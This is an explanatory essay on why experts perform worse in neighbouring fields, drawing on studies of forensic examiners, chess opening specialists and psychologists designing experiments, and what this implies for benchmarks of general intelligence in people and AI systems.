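# Why experts fall short in related fields, and what that means for measuring general intelligence

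## What the question is and the terms it needs

Expertise is the skill a person builds through long practice in one field, and much of it does not transfer to other fields, even related ones. Related fields share training, methods or subject matter, as cardiology and pulmonology do. Forensic examiners are a useful example because they do similar work on different materials, judging whether two faces, two fingerprints or two spent cartridge cases come from the same source. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) gave 85 such examiners (13 for faces, 42 for fingerprints, 30 for firearms) and 93 untrained people 40 pairs of each kind. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is zero for guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling matching from non-matching pairs. On fingerprints, the fingerprint examiners averaged 2.91, the face and firearms examiners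 together averaged 1.60, and the untrained people averaged 0.38.

Gaps like the one between 2.91 and 1.60 raise the question of why people who excel in one field do worse in a neighbouring one. They also matter for testing. If a high score in one field is such weak evidence of ability in a neighbouring field, then a high score on any list of fields may be weak evidence of ability in fields not on the list, and no single benchmark or set of tasks could show that a person or an AI system is general. The same numbers also support a more optimistic reading, since the face and firearms examiners did far better on fingerprints than people with no forensic training. Some of what made them good in their own fields evidently carried over.

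### Measuring a gap

Researchers usually state such gaps in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 85 is one standard deviation below average. Fingerprint scores within the two groups of examiners have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, so the 1.31-point gap between the groups is 1.83 standard deviations. The gap is 0.51 standard deviations for faces and 0.54 for cartridge cases. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) cites a loss of about one standard deviation for chess masters on positions from openings they do not play.

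Only the fingerprint figure is really solid. Growns and colleagues planned to recruit 50 examiners per discipline but did not find enough, so they used exploratory comparisons instead. In those comparisons, the gaps for faces and cartridge cases only just reach statistical significance.

The fingerprint examiners averaged 3.14 on cartridge cases and 2.91 on fingerprints, but this doesn't mean they are better at firearms work. The cartridge pairs were easier (untrained people scored 2.31 on them). A gap between raw scores in two fields shows a difference in skill only when different people answer the same questions, or when the scores have been corrected for difficulty.

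A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In *Match me if you can*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) tested 248 untrained people on faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases and prints stamped with carved potatoes. All the correlations were positive, but those between faces and the other three materials averaged only about 0.27 in one experiment and 0.29 in the other. With a correlation of 0.27, people who score two standard deviations above average on faces will, on average, score only about half a standard deviation above average on another material, which statisticians call regression towards the mean.

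Researchers usually test AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The human baseline is the score of people on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on who those people were. A program with a sensitivity of 2.0 on the fingerprint pairs would score far above untrained people (0.38) and well below fingerprint examiners (2.91). The baseline also depends on how researchers combine the results. If ten people each solve a different tenth of a benchmark, their average score is 10%, but together they have solved all of it.

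### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the confusion about general intelligence comes from one word doing duty for three different properties.

The plainest of them is breadth, or performing well in many fields now. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define it as an average:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is a distribution over tasks, which sets each task's weight. They imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that excels at both and fails at polo. With invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, that robot averages 0.9 on the chosen pair, 0.6 on all three sports with equal weights, and 0.18 if polo makes up 80% of the matches. So a test of breadth needs tasks from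 many fields, chosen without regard to what the system is already good at, and a justification for their weights.

Dhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition assumes no fixed list of tasks. That seems right for the definition but less so for a test, which has to use a finite list. Other proposed definitions also leave the tasks unspecified. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the graded levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. Their paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them distinguish a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison.

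Being *able to learn* many fields is a different property. A bright school leaver cannot read an electrocardiogram or draft a contract, but could learn to do either. A program made of fifty separately trained parts might do well in fifty fields and fail in the fifty-first. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that benchmarks that pool many fixed tasks still look at skills and do not directly assess flexibility or generality. The underlying worry, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises it, is that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. A test of learning ability therefore has to set tasks that are new to the test-taker, and ideally it records how much practice or how many examples the test-taker needs to succeed.

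Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean one underlying ability that shows in every field. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed a single quantity to explain the pattern. The general factor is the statistical version of this idea, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests. Krakauer stresses that "general intelligence" in this literature describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities there are.

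Testing for a general factor requires many tests and many test-takers, because correlations between tests depend on differences between test-takers. A single AI system's results therefore cannot reveal a general factor, however high and broad they are. Even a strong pattern of correlations does not establish its cause. A single mental capacity could produce it, but so could many small skills that different tests share. For this reason, Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the causal claim.

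These meanings are related. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, recounts the psychologist Raymond Cattell's division of the general factor into fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities that a person has acquired over time. That is close to the difference between learning ability and breadth. But a skill can be general in one sense and not in another, as forensic skill was in this study. As a group, the 85 examiners beat untrained people on every material, including objects that none of them had seen before (2.29 against 1.41), which is a modest kind of breadth. Yet among the examiners themselves, the correlation between scores inside and outside their own field was -0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no sign of one ability that made the same individuals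 good at both. Growns and colleagues suggest that training may have squeezed the examiners' scores in their own field into a narrow range, which would hide a correlation.

Cases of human specialisation are most directly evidence about breadth. They are much weaker evidence about learning ability, since a doctor who performs poorly in a neighbouring specialty today might master it in a year. This distinction matters for the dispute over whether humans count as general at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American, denies that any general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural".

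### Transfer and identical elements

Transfer means applying skill gained in one task or field to another. A century ago, many schools defended teaching Latin and mathematics by claiming that they strengthened the mind as a whole. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested a small version of that belief. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they marked words containing other pairs of letters. If practice had sharpened "observation" in general, they should have improved about as much on the other pairs as on the one they practised.

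Accuracy improved most for words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, pairs that each include one of the practised letters, on pages laid out like the practice pages. Speed carried over better than accuracy, perhaps because the same habits of eye movement work on any page of print. In a related experiment, one subject practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time by 30% and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the time barely changed and the errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments rough and warned against relying on any individual record, which is fair given how few people took part.

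This work led to the theory of identical elements, according to which skill carries over from one task to another only as far as the tasks share components. Gobet and colleagues illustrate it with a pianist who faces a violin concerto. The pianist can use music theory to understand the piece, because harmony and notation are the same for both instruments, but cannot play it without extensive further training, because playing the piano doesn't teach bowing. Some components are field-specific skills, which are of little use elsewhere, such as bowing or knowing which fingerprint features are rare. Others are field-general skills, such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment.

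On this view, the amount of transfer between two fields should depend on how closely related they are. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as transfer between closely related fields, such as algebra and geometry, and far transfer as transfer between loosely related fields, such as algebra and Chinese. They pooled 14 meta-analyses of programmes that trained people in working memory, video games, music or chess, with 21,968 participants in all. Near transfer remained after they allowed for placebo effects. Far transfer was zero once they kept only studies whose control group also did some activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Many researchers in cognitive training remain more hopeful about far transfer, and fairly short courses are weak evidence about the effects of twenty years in a profession. Still, the theory of identical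 elements predicts this pattern.

The theory's weak spot is the word "component", because anyone who may name the shared component after seeing a result can explain any result. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) found that fingerprint examiners were better than novices at comparing faces. But *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* (Searston and Tangen, 2017) found that when fingerprint experts had to find the odd one out among upside-down faces, they were not reliably more accurate than novices and were much slower. Perhaps the shared component is careful comparison of two images, which helps with pairs but not with searching. That sounds plausible, but it would be much more valuable if someone had predicted it before seeing the results.

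### What could produce the gap

Three explanations are on the table for any gap between related fields, and nothing prevents all of them from being true at once.

The obvious explanation is that experts from a related field lack field-specific knowledge. If this explains most of the gap, the gap should be large where the material is unfamiliar to outsiders and should shrink as they study it. The forensic numbers fit the prediction about familiarity. The gap is 0.51 standard deviations for faces, which everybody has a lifetime of practice with, and 1.83 for fingerprints, whose ridges hardly anybody has compared.

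Because abilities are imperfectly correlated, people chosen for excelling at one task will, on average, be less outstanding at another. This would produce a gap even if there were nothing to learn. The untrained people in the 2022 experiments by Growns and colleagues had no specialty, but those who were best at faces were often not the best at cartridge cases. Extra teaching in the neighbouring field would not remove this effect.

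The last possible explanation is selection, of people or of questions. People with an eye for detail may be more likely to go into forensic work, so some of what looks like transfer may have been there before training. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, describe a similar pattern in chess and music. Chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent than average, but the benefits of teaching children chess or music shrink in better experiments. This suggests that the link exists more because able people take up these pursuits than because the pursuits make them more able. This kind of selection raises experts' scores outside their field, which makes the gap look smaller than missing knowledge alone would make it. The selection of questions can make the gap larger or smaller. Growns and colleagues deliberately kept the pairs that had best separated strong performers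 in earlier testing, and different pairs would have given gaps of a different size.

Their study cannot show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap, because they tested everyone only once, after training. Separating the causes would require testing people on all the materials, training them on one, and then testing them again. Research on fingerprint trainees provides some of this evidence. Skill before training predicts later performance, and after twelve months of the same training, trainees' accuracy still ranges from 77% to 87%.

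## Chess masters outside their own openings

The gap in experts' performance between neighbouring fields is easier to measure in chess than in forensic work. Competitive players have ratings on a common scale, and players with the same rating specialise in different openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game. Researchers can therefore give equally strong players the same positions and see whether each does better on those from their own opening. It also helps that chess players enjoy looking for the best move, as Gobet and colleagues point out.

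### The rating scale and the openings

A player's Elo rating rises when they do better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) describe ratings as normally distributed, with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Psychologists usually count players rated 2000 to 2200 as candidate masters, 2200 to 2400 as masters, 2400 to 2500 as international masters and above 2500 as grandmasters. A typical candidate master is therefore about three standard deviations above the average rated player.

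The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. In a common version of the formula, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in points and a draw counts as half a win. A difference of 200 points gives about 0.76. Chassy and Gobet give 75.8% for 200 points and 91.9% for 400, and call these chances of winning. Strictly they are shares of the available points, since strong players draw a lot of games.

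The French Defence and the Sicilian Defence are both replies to White opening with the king's pawn moved two squares. In the French, Black moves the king's pawn one square, and the pawns in the centre often end up locked together. In the Sicilian, Black moves a pawn on the queen's side two squares, and the game usually becomes more open and lopsided. Both openings have the same rules and goal, so they are about as closely related as two fields can be.

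Still, there is a lot to learn in each opening. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known opening moves and noted where one of the players first departed from it. Stronger players followed known moves for longer. From this and an assumption about how many reasonable moves there are at each turn, they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The estimate is rough because it depends on that assumption and players sometimes leave the known moves on purpose to surprise an opponent. Chassy and Gobet call knowledge of these moves "monochrestic" (single-use), since a memorised move is useful in only one sequence, while principles, strategies and tactical tricks have many uses.

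Specialisation also seems to grow with skill. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022), an analysis of game records, found that expert players use their favourite opening significantly more often than their second favourite, while beginners use the two about equally. But most players reach their favourite opening in only 10% to 30% of their games. This is to be expected, since the opponent makes half the moves and a specialist in the French Defence can play it only with Black. A player's rating therefore reflects many games outside their favourite opening as well as those within it.

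### French and Sicilian specialists

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested specialists in the French Defence and specialists in the Sicilian Defence in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009). The players were at three levels: candidate masters, masters, and a top group of international masters and grandmasters. They recalled some positions from memory and looked for the best move in others. Some positions came from the French, some from the Sicilian, and some were not recognisably from either.

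Both groups saw the same positions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. If $g$ is the players' general skill, $c$ is how easy a set of positions is, and $h$ is the benefit of specialising, the group that specialises in those positions scores $g + c + h$ and the other group scores $g + c$. The difference is $h$, provided that the groups are equal in general skill. We can check this with the neutral positions, where neither group has the benefit of specialising.

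All but one of the players did best on positions from their own opening. In both memory and problem solving, players tested on their own opening performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation higher. That difference is 200 Elo points, the full range from candidate master to master. Conversely, Chassy and Gobet write that a grandmaster outside her speciality would play only at the level of a master.

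If the loss carried over to a whole game, a specialist facing an equally rated opponent who did not know the opening would expect about 76% of the points instead of 50%. It is less clear whether it does carry over, because recalling a position and solving a problem are only parts of playing a game, and the opening matters less as pieces leave the board. But a single bad move in the opening can decide the rest of the game. The 76% is better read as an illustration of the size of the gap than as a forecast of results.

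The gap isn't directly comparable with the larger figure of 1.83 standard deviations for fingerprints, because the units differ. The fingerprint figure uses the spread among professional examiners, while the chess figure uses the spread among rated players of every strength, which is wider than the spread among experts. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the ratings of 11 masters had a standard deviation of only 58 points, partly because the title covers a narrow band. Measured against that spread, a loss of 200 points is nearly three and a half standard deviations.

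Missing knowledge is the natural explanation for the loss. Regression towards the mean probably contributes little, since the researchers matched players on overall rating and did not pick them for unusually good results in their own opening. Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because players choose their openings, and Chassy and Gobet note that they try to reach positions that suit their style. A player who handles wild tactical positions badly may have taken up the French for that reason, and might do worse in the Sicilian even after studying it equally hard. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign young players to openings at random and wait several years.

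### What a specialist recognises

The usual account of what chess specialists know begins with a memory experiment in which players look at a position for five seconds, then try to rebuild it on an empty board. Strong players do this very well when the position comes from a real game. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that their advantage almost disappears when the pieces stand on random squares. A generally better memory would help with both kinds of board, so the advantage must depend on something that real positions contain and random ones mostly lack.

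William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that strong players remember small, familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They had compared how players rebuilt a position from memory with how they copied one that stayed in view, and found that a master placed pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so a beginner who can hold five remembers perhaps five pieces, while a master who holds five groups of five remembers most of the pieces on the board.

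Players also link some chunks in memory to moves that tend to be good when the chunk appears, so recognizing one of these chunks gives them a short list of moves to consider before calculating. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000, all based on indirect evidence such as computer simulations of the recall task.

Later experiments showed that strong players can remember several briefly shown boards at once, which small chunks alone could not explain. Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed template theory to account for this. In their theory, frequently used chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. A specialist in the French Defence might have a template whose core is the locked central pawns, with slots for the positions of the knights and bishops. On recognising the pawns, the player has to take in only where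 those pieces are.

Outside their own openings, chess masters recognize fewer patterns and fewer moves come to mind. In the 2009 experiment, players looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives when the problems came from their own opening than when they came from outside it. Considering more alternatives sharply limits how far ahead a player can look. A player who considers two moves at every turn can look five turns ahead by examining 62 positions (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). With four moves at every turn, looking just three turns ahead takes 84 (4 + 16 + 64).

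Masters are also skilled at search, which probably explains some of the strength they keep in unfamiliar openings. Chassy and Gobet review experiments in which stronger players searched much more than weaker ones when positions were very complex and they had enough time. In simple positions or under time pressure, experts relied mostly on recognition. Gobet and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on other professions, where experts who cannot use specialised knowledge fall back on general methods and lose some of their skill.

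Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet concluded from the 2009 results that the search for general problem-solving strategies to teach to future experts is unlikely to succeed. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. It shows that specialised knowledge is worth about 200 points to people who are already very strong, but not how much general methods help them or what would happen if a teacher taught those methods to beginners.

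Gobet and Simon pooled the experiments in 1996 and found that stronger chess players had a small but reliable advantage in remembering random positions, which was not apparent at first. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, by Gobet and Waters, tested 36 players on positions randomised in several ways and also found an effect of skill. A later analysis by Giovanni Sala and Gobet covered 45 studies and 1,401 participants in fields from bridge to taxi driving. Expertise correlated with memory for scrambled material at 0.42 in games, 0.36 in programming and 0.69 in music, where shuffling notes probably leaves more of the structure intact. The correlations for sports (0.30) and the remaining fields (0.24) were not statistically significant.

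The simplest explanation is that a few familiar groups of pieces survive by chance, and a person who knows more groups will spot more of them. That may not be the full explanation. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* mentions an expert who noticed that three white pawns happened to form a diagonal, which means nothing in chess but is an easy way to remember them. If experts look for such regularities, part of their advantage comes from a strategy rather than from known patterns, and a strategy might transfer more widely.

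Researchers also still dispute whether stored patterns explain recall of real positions. Lane and Chang argue in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that stronger players also have better conceptual knowledge, which helps them make sense of a position and so remember it. For example, a specialist in the French Defense knows that one of Black's bishops tends to get stuck behind its own pawns. That concept applies to any position with the same kind of pawns, whatever the opening. The more a master's skill consists of such concepts, the more of it should survive a change of opening. A loss of 200 points fits both accounts, since a specialist has more patterns and more concepts for the positions he plays every week.

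### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Recognising a pattern can also hurt a player's choice of move, because an adequate move that comes to mind quickly can keep the player from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, measured it with a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a famous trick that children learn, in which White gives up the queen to trap Black's king behind its own pieces. It takes five moves, while the other, less familiar way takes three.

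The researchers asked 34 experts to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw a second version of the position, with one bishop on a different square so that the three-move mate still worked but the smothered mate did not. A group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players | Number | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
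|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 5.5 | 100% | not shown |
| International masters | 6 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 2 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | 0 | not shown | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate found it once the smothered mate was removed, so they had not missed it for lack of knowledge. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues compared groups of players three standard deviations apart in skill. International masters facing both solutions (50%) did about as well as Class A players facing only the shorter one (63%), and masters (18%) did about as well as Class B players (13%). Their main result was therefore that a familiar solution reduces an expert's performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

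These groups are tiny, and the match between candidate masters and Class C players, both at 0%, is very weak evidence. The second experiment is more convincing. It used 36 different experts and more ordinary tactical problems, four of which were hard enough to separate the players. The top group found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players, who saw the versions without the familiar solution, found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

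The weaker players had an easier task, so this result doesn't show that amateurs can outplay masters. When the researchers gave the original smothered-mate position to several players below candidate master level, all of them missed the shorter solution. The three standard deviations measure how much harder a problem becomes when a tempting answer is available, not how well a master plays in general.

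The experts who failed in the first experiment did look for a better solution, but they gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, roughly the time that the successful players needed. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none did.

More skilled players were less susceptible to the effect, which counts against the popular idea that experts become more rigid as they learn more. All six grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first but still found the shorter one. Six players are a small basis for calling grandmasters immune, however. The study's statistical model, fitted to all the experts, gives a typical grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate, compared with 12% for a master and 1% for a candidate master.

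The third experiment pointed the same way. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three positions. A well-known plan worked in the first, and a bishop's placement ruled it out in the second. In the third, the bishop was still in the way, but the plan worked again because a knight had moved. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan there, but none of the seven masters and candidate masters did. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players also owe their flexibility to knowledge, because they have met the less familiar ideas often enough to recall them within seconds.

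Experts working in a related field may apply the wrong knowledge as well as lack the right knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers changed the rules of bridge. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, though they still played the modified game better. Findings of this kind do not always replicate. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of water in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled replication found that people experienced in handling liquids were better at it.

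The 2009 experiment with French and Sicilian players does not show how much of the loss came from misleading patterns. However, the players considered more moves than usual outside their opening, whereas a player fixed on a wrong idea should consider too few. Their search therefore looks more like the result of a shortage of ideas.

### How good a master still is

A loss of 200 points takes a grandmaster rated 2550 down to 2350, which is still a master's rating. It takes a master from 2300 to 2100, which is three standard deviations above the average. By the formula for expected scores, a player rated 2100 would score about 97% of the points against an opponent rated 1500. That 600-point lead is three times the size of the loss, though writers who use chess to argue that human intelligence is not general usually stress the loss.

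Chess masters lose a little of their skill in another opening, but nearly all of it when the task is no longer chess. According to Gobet and colleagues, chess players' perceptual skill does not help them remember shapes, and their planning skill does not carry over to the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning. This pattern fits the theory of identical elements.

*The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* argues that experts often cannot transfer their skill even to fields that seem similar, and that novices sometimes outperform them in novel circumstances. "Brittle" describes the candidate masters who overlooked a three-move checkmate, but not the French Defence specialists, who played measurably worse in the Sicilian and were still far better than ordinary players.

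The loss may not be permanent. Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as a condensed form of decades of other people's analysis, which a player can learn fairly easily without repeating the work. A French Defence specialist who studied the Sicilian might well recover much of the 200 points.

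## Scientists designing experiments outside their own subfield

Chess masters can often rely on having seen a similar position before. Researchers try to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, so recognition should help them less and general methods of investigation more. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) tested how much of a researcher's skill is general by giving the same problem about memory to four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who did not, and 30 undergraduates.

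The two groups of psychologists had similar careers. On average, the memory researchers had held a doctorate for 17.5 years and published 41 journal articles, compared with 13 years and 36 articles for the others. But the memory researchers averaged about 20 publications on memory, and the others 1.5. A skill that both groups show on a memory problem is therefore probably field-general, while one that only the memory researchers show probably depends on knowing their field. Comparing the psychologists with the students, none of whom had taken a course in research methods, helps check whether any bright adult would have the skill.

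### A laboratory on a screen

The problem was to explain why people remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they do it all at once, which is called the spacing effect. Everyone read about two possible causes. According to the shifting context theory, people link what they learn to their surroundings and mood. These change gradually, so someone who spaces out the sessions forms a wider range of links, and the conditions at the test are more likely to match one of them. According to the frequency regularity theory, the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the material, so people forget words more slowly if they met them a week apart than if they met them twice within ten minutes.

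Participants had up to 40 minutes to decide whether either theory, both or neither was correct. They worked with a program called the Simulated Psychology Lab, in which imaginary volunteers studied a list of words and later took a memory test. For each experiment, the participant set six variables:

- how many times the volunteers studied the list (two to five)
- the time between study sessions (one minute to 20 days)
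- whether the sessions all took place in the same context, or in different rooms or moods
- the delay between the last session and the test (one minute to 20 days)
- whether the test took place in the same context as the studying
- the kind of test: recalling the words freely, recognising them, or completing them from their first letters

A participant could hold a variable constant or compare two or three values of it, and could vary up to four variables at once. This allowed almost 400,000 different experiments. The program then asked for a prediction of the percentage of words that volunteers would remember in each condition, and showed the results next to the predictions. An example in Schunn and Anderson (1997), in *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, compares two gaps between sessions and three delays before the test, with the participant's predictions in brackets:

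| Time between sessions | Test after 5 minutes | Test after 20 minutes | Test after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% (90%) | 23% (70%) | 9% (30%) |
| 20 minutes | 58% (95%) | 38% (80%) | 25% (70%) |

The researchers told participants that the results came from real experiments, but they had generated them with a formula and a little random noise. In the formula, holding the study sessions in the same context had no effect, which contradicts the shifting context theory. The frequency regularity theory was roughly right. However, volunteers in the made-up results did better when the test context matched the study context, which could mislead participants. Schunn and Anderson's *Acquiring Expertise in Science* gives "there is a context effect" as an example of a student's reason for accepting the shifting context theory. Many of the psychologists complained that the task was unfairly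 complex, according to Schunn and Anderson's *Scientific Discovery* (1998).

### What carried over

All four memory researchers concluded that the shifting context theory was wrong, but a much smaller share of the other participants did. The groups spent about the same time on the task (34 to 38 minutes on average), but the memory researchers ran an average of only 2.8 experiments, compared with 4.8 for the other psychologists and between five and six for the students.

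The outsiders gave much worse answers than the memory researchers but compared better in how they worked. Schunn and Anderson could score separate skills because they recorded every choice participants made and asked them to think aloud.

| Who showed the skill | Skill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups of psychologists | Designing experiments to test the stated theories | All ten mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment; 7 of the 30 students did |
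| Both groups of psychologists | Choosing sensible values for variables | No psychologist broke the rules of thumb; students had violation rates of 38% and 33% |
| Both groups of psychologists | Using evidence to judge the theories | No psychologist relied on opinion alone; more than a third of students did for at least one theory |
| Both groups of psychologists | Reading interactions between variables | 5 of the 6 psychologists who could have seen the main interaction reported it correctly; 5 of 18 students did |
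| Mainly memory researchers | Choosing useful time ranges | All four did so every time; the other psychologists and the students often failed to |
| Mainly memory researchers | Varying the kind of memory test | They did this more often than the other psychologists |

Any experimenter might know the rules of thumb for choosing sensible values. For example, comparing two study sessions with five is a stronger test of whether repetition matters than comparing two with three. The students' neglect of the theories is more surprising, since the task was to test them. Students who did not mention the theories tended to start by varying the number of study sessions, which has little to do with either theory but was at the top left of the screen.

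The skills in the last two rows of the table depend on knowing about memory. The frequency regularity theory makes important predictions for tests given after a delay about as long as the gap between sessions. Someone who spaces the sessions minutes apart and tests ten days later misses that case. Memory researchers also know that many effects appear on some kinds of test but not on others. In the formula, spacing made no difference when volunteers completed words from their first letters, which the frequency regularity theory cannot explain. The psychologists were more likely than the students to notice such problems, so they were less likely to accept the theory, even though it was the better of the two.

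The outside psychologists kept their experiments simple, usually varying one or two things at a time. The memory researchers ran larger experiments and could interpret them. The students also ran large experiments, but they were often overwhelmed by the tables, and half of the students tried to vary more than four variables at once. Scoring simplicity alone would have grouped the memory researchers with the students. Keeping experiments simple is good advice for people who don't know a field well, and the outside psychologists seem to have followed it.

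The two groups of psychologists did equally well overall on the ten skills that Schunn and Anderson classed as field-general, and far better than the undergraduates. On the three field-specific skills, the outside psychologists did no better than the undergraduates. An expert in the general skills can therefore still be a beginner in the field-specific ones, even on the same problem. Although the outside psychologists scored nearly perfectly on the general skills, they reached the right answer less reliably than the memory researchers did.

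### Soviet farming and cola

Two earlier studies made similar comparisons. Schunn and Anderson describe the first, in which Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would increase production. The participants were political scientists specialising in the Soviet Union, political scientists specialising in other areas, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

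Both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions, while the chemists and students spent little time on this and proposed many concrete ones. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. So some of the political scientists' skills carried over from one region to another. But the chemists, despite their scientific training, did no better than the undergraduates on anything Voss and colleagues measured.

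This result fits poorly with the idea of a general scientific skill. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. That is possible, but skills that people can apply only in fields they know are of little use to them elsewhere.

The second study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), stayed within psychology. Schraagen asked participants to design a study for the manufacturer of Coca-Cola to find out what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. The experts were psychologists, some specialising in the senses and others in different areas. Schraagen compared them with undergraduates and with graduate students who did not specialise in the senses.

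Both groups of experts spent longer on the task, produced more solutions and worked in a more orderly way. They made sure they understood the question, chose a general type of study, developed it, and then applied principles of good design. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, explains how experts can do this without specialised knowledge. An experienced psychologist treats a new question as an instance of a familiar one. For example, whether witnesses remember the face of a criminal they saw briefly is a question about recognition, and psychologists have a standard plan for studying recognition. They also know general precautions, such as varying the order of the conditions so that the effects of one on the next cancel out.

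Yet specialists rated the outsiders' designs considerably worse. The plans were logical but unlikely to work in practice. An outsider would probably know to vary the order of the drinks, for instance, but might not know how long the taste of one lingers and interferes with the next. Schraagen concluded that the outsiders' reasoning kept its form but was weaker in content. Running the studies would have been a slightly better test than ratings, because specialists may prefer designs that look like their own.

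Schraagen's participants had to come up with everything themselves, whereas the Simulated Psychology Lab supplied much of what outsiders lack. It gave participants two theories, a list of variables that might matter and a basic kind of experiment, as Schunn and Anderson acknowledge. An outsider starting from scratch might never have thought of varying the kind of memory test, but here the variable was on the screen and participants had to choose a value for it. The 1999 study therefore probably understates the field-specific part of expertise in ordinary research.

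### How much ten psychologists can show

Schunn and Anderson's main conclusion in 1999 was that the two groups of psychologists do not differ in their general skills. Small groups make this kind of conclusion too easy to reach, because even a big difference may not be statistically significant. Psychologists usually count a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. To avoid overlooking real differences, Schunn and Anderson also marked those that chance would produce up to 20% of the time.

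The lenient 20% threshold makes differences between the groups easier to find. That suits the skills the groups supposedly share, but for the skills that supposedly belong to memory researchers, it makes the predicted result easier to get. The differences in choosing time ranges and in varying the memory test passed only this threshold, which about one in five comparisons would pass by chance if there were no real difference. The evidence is stronger when the three field-specific skills are combined, because the memory researchers' lead then passes the usual 5% threshold.

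Even with a 20% threshold, the study could have missed large differences between the groups. Suppose all four memory researchers had a skill and three of the six other psychologists lacked it. A two-sided Fisher exact test, the standard test for yes-or-no results in small groups, gives a probability of exactly 0.2, which just fails to count as a difference. The study would then have classed the skill as shared, even though half of the outsiders lacked it.

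Schunn and Anderson answered this worry by noting that the outsiders scored close to the maximum, so they evidently had the skills. That is a good answer for the skill of testing the theories, since all six outsiders succeeded at it, but six people are a small sample. If 40% of such psychologists lacked the skill, a random group of six would include none of them about one time in 20.

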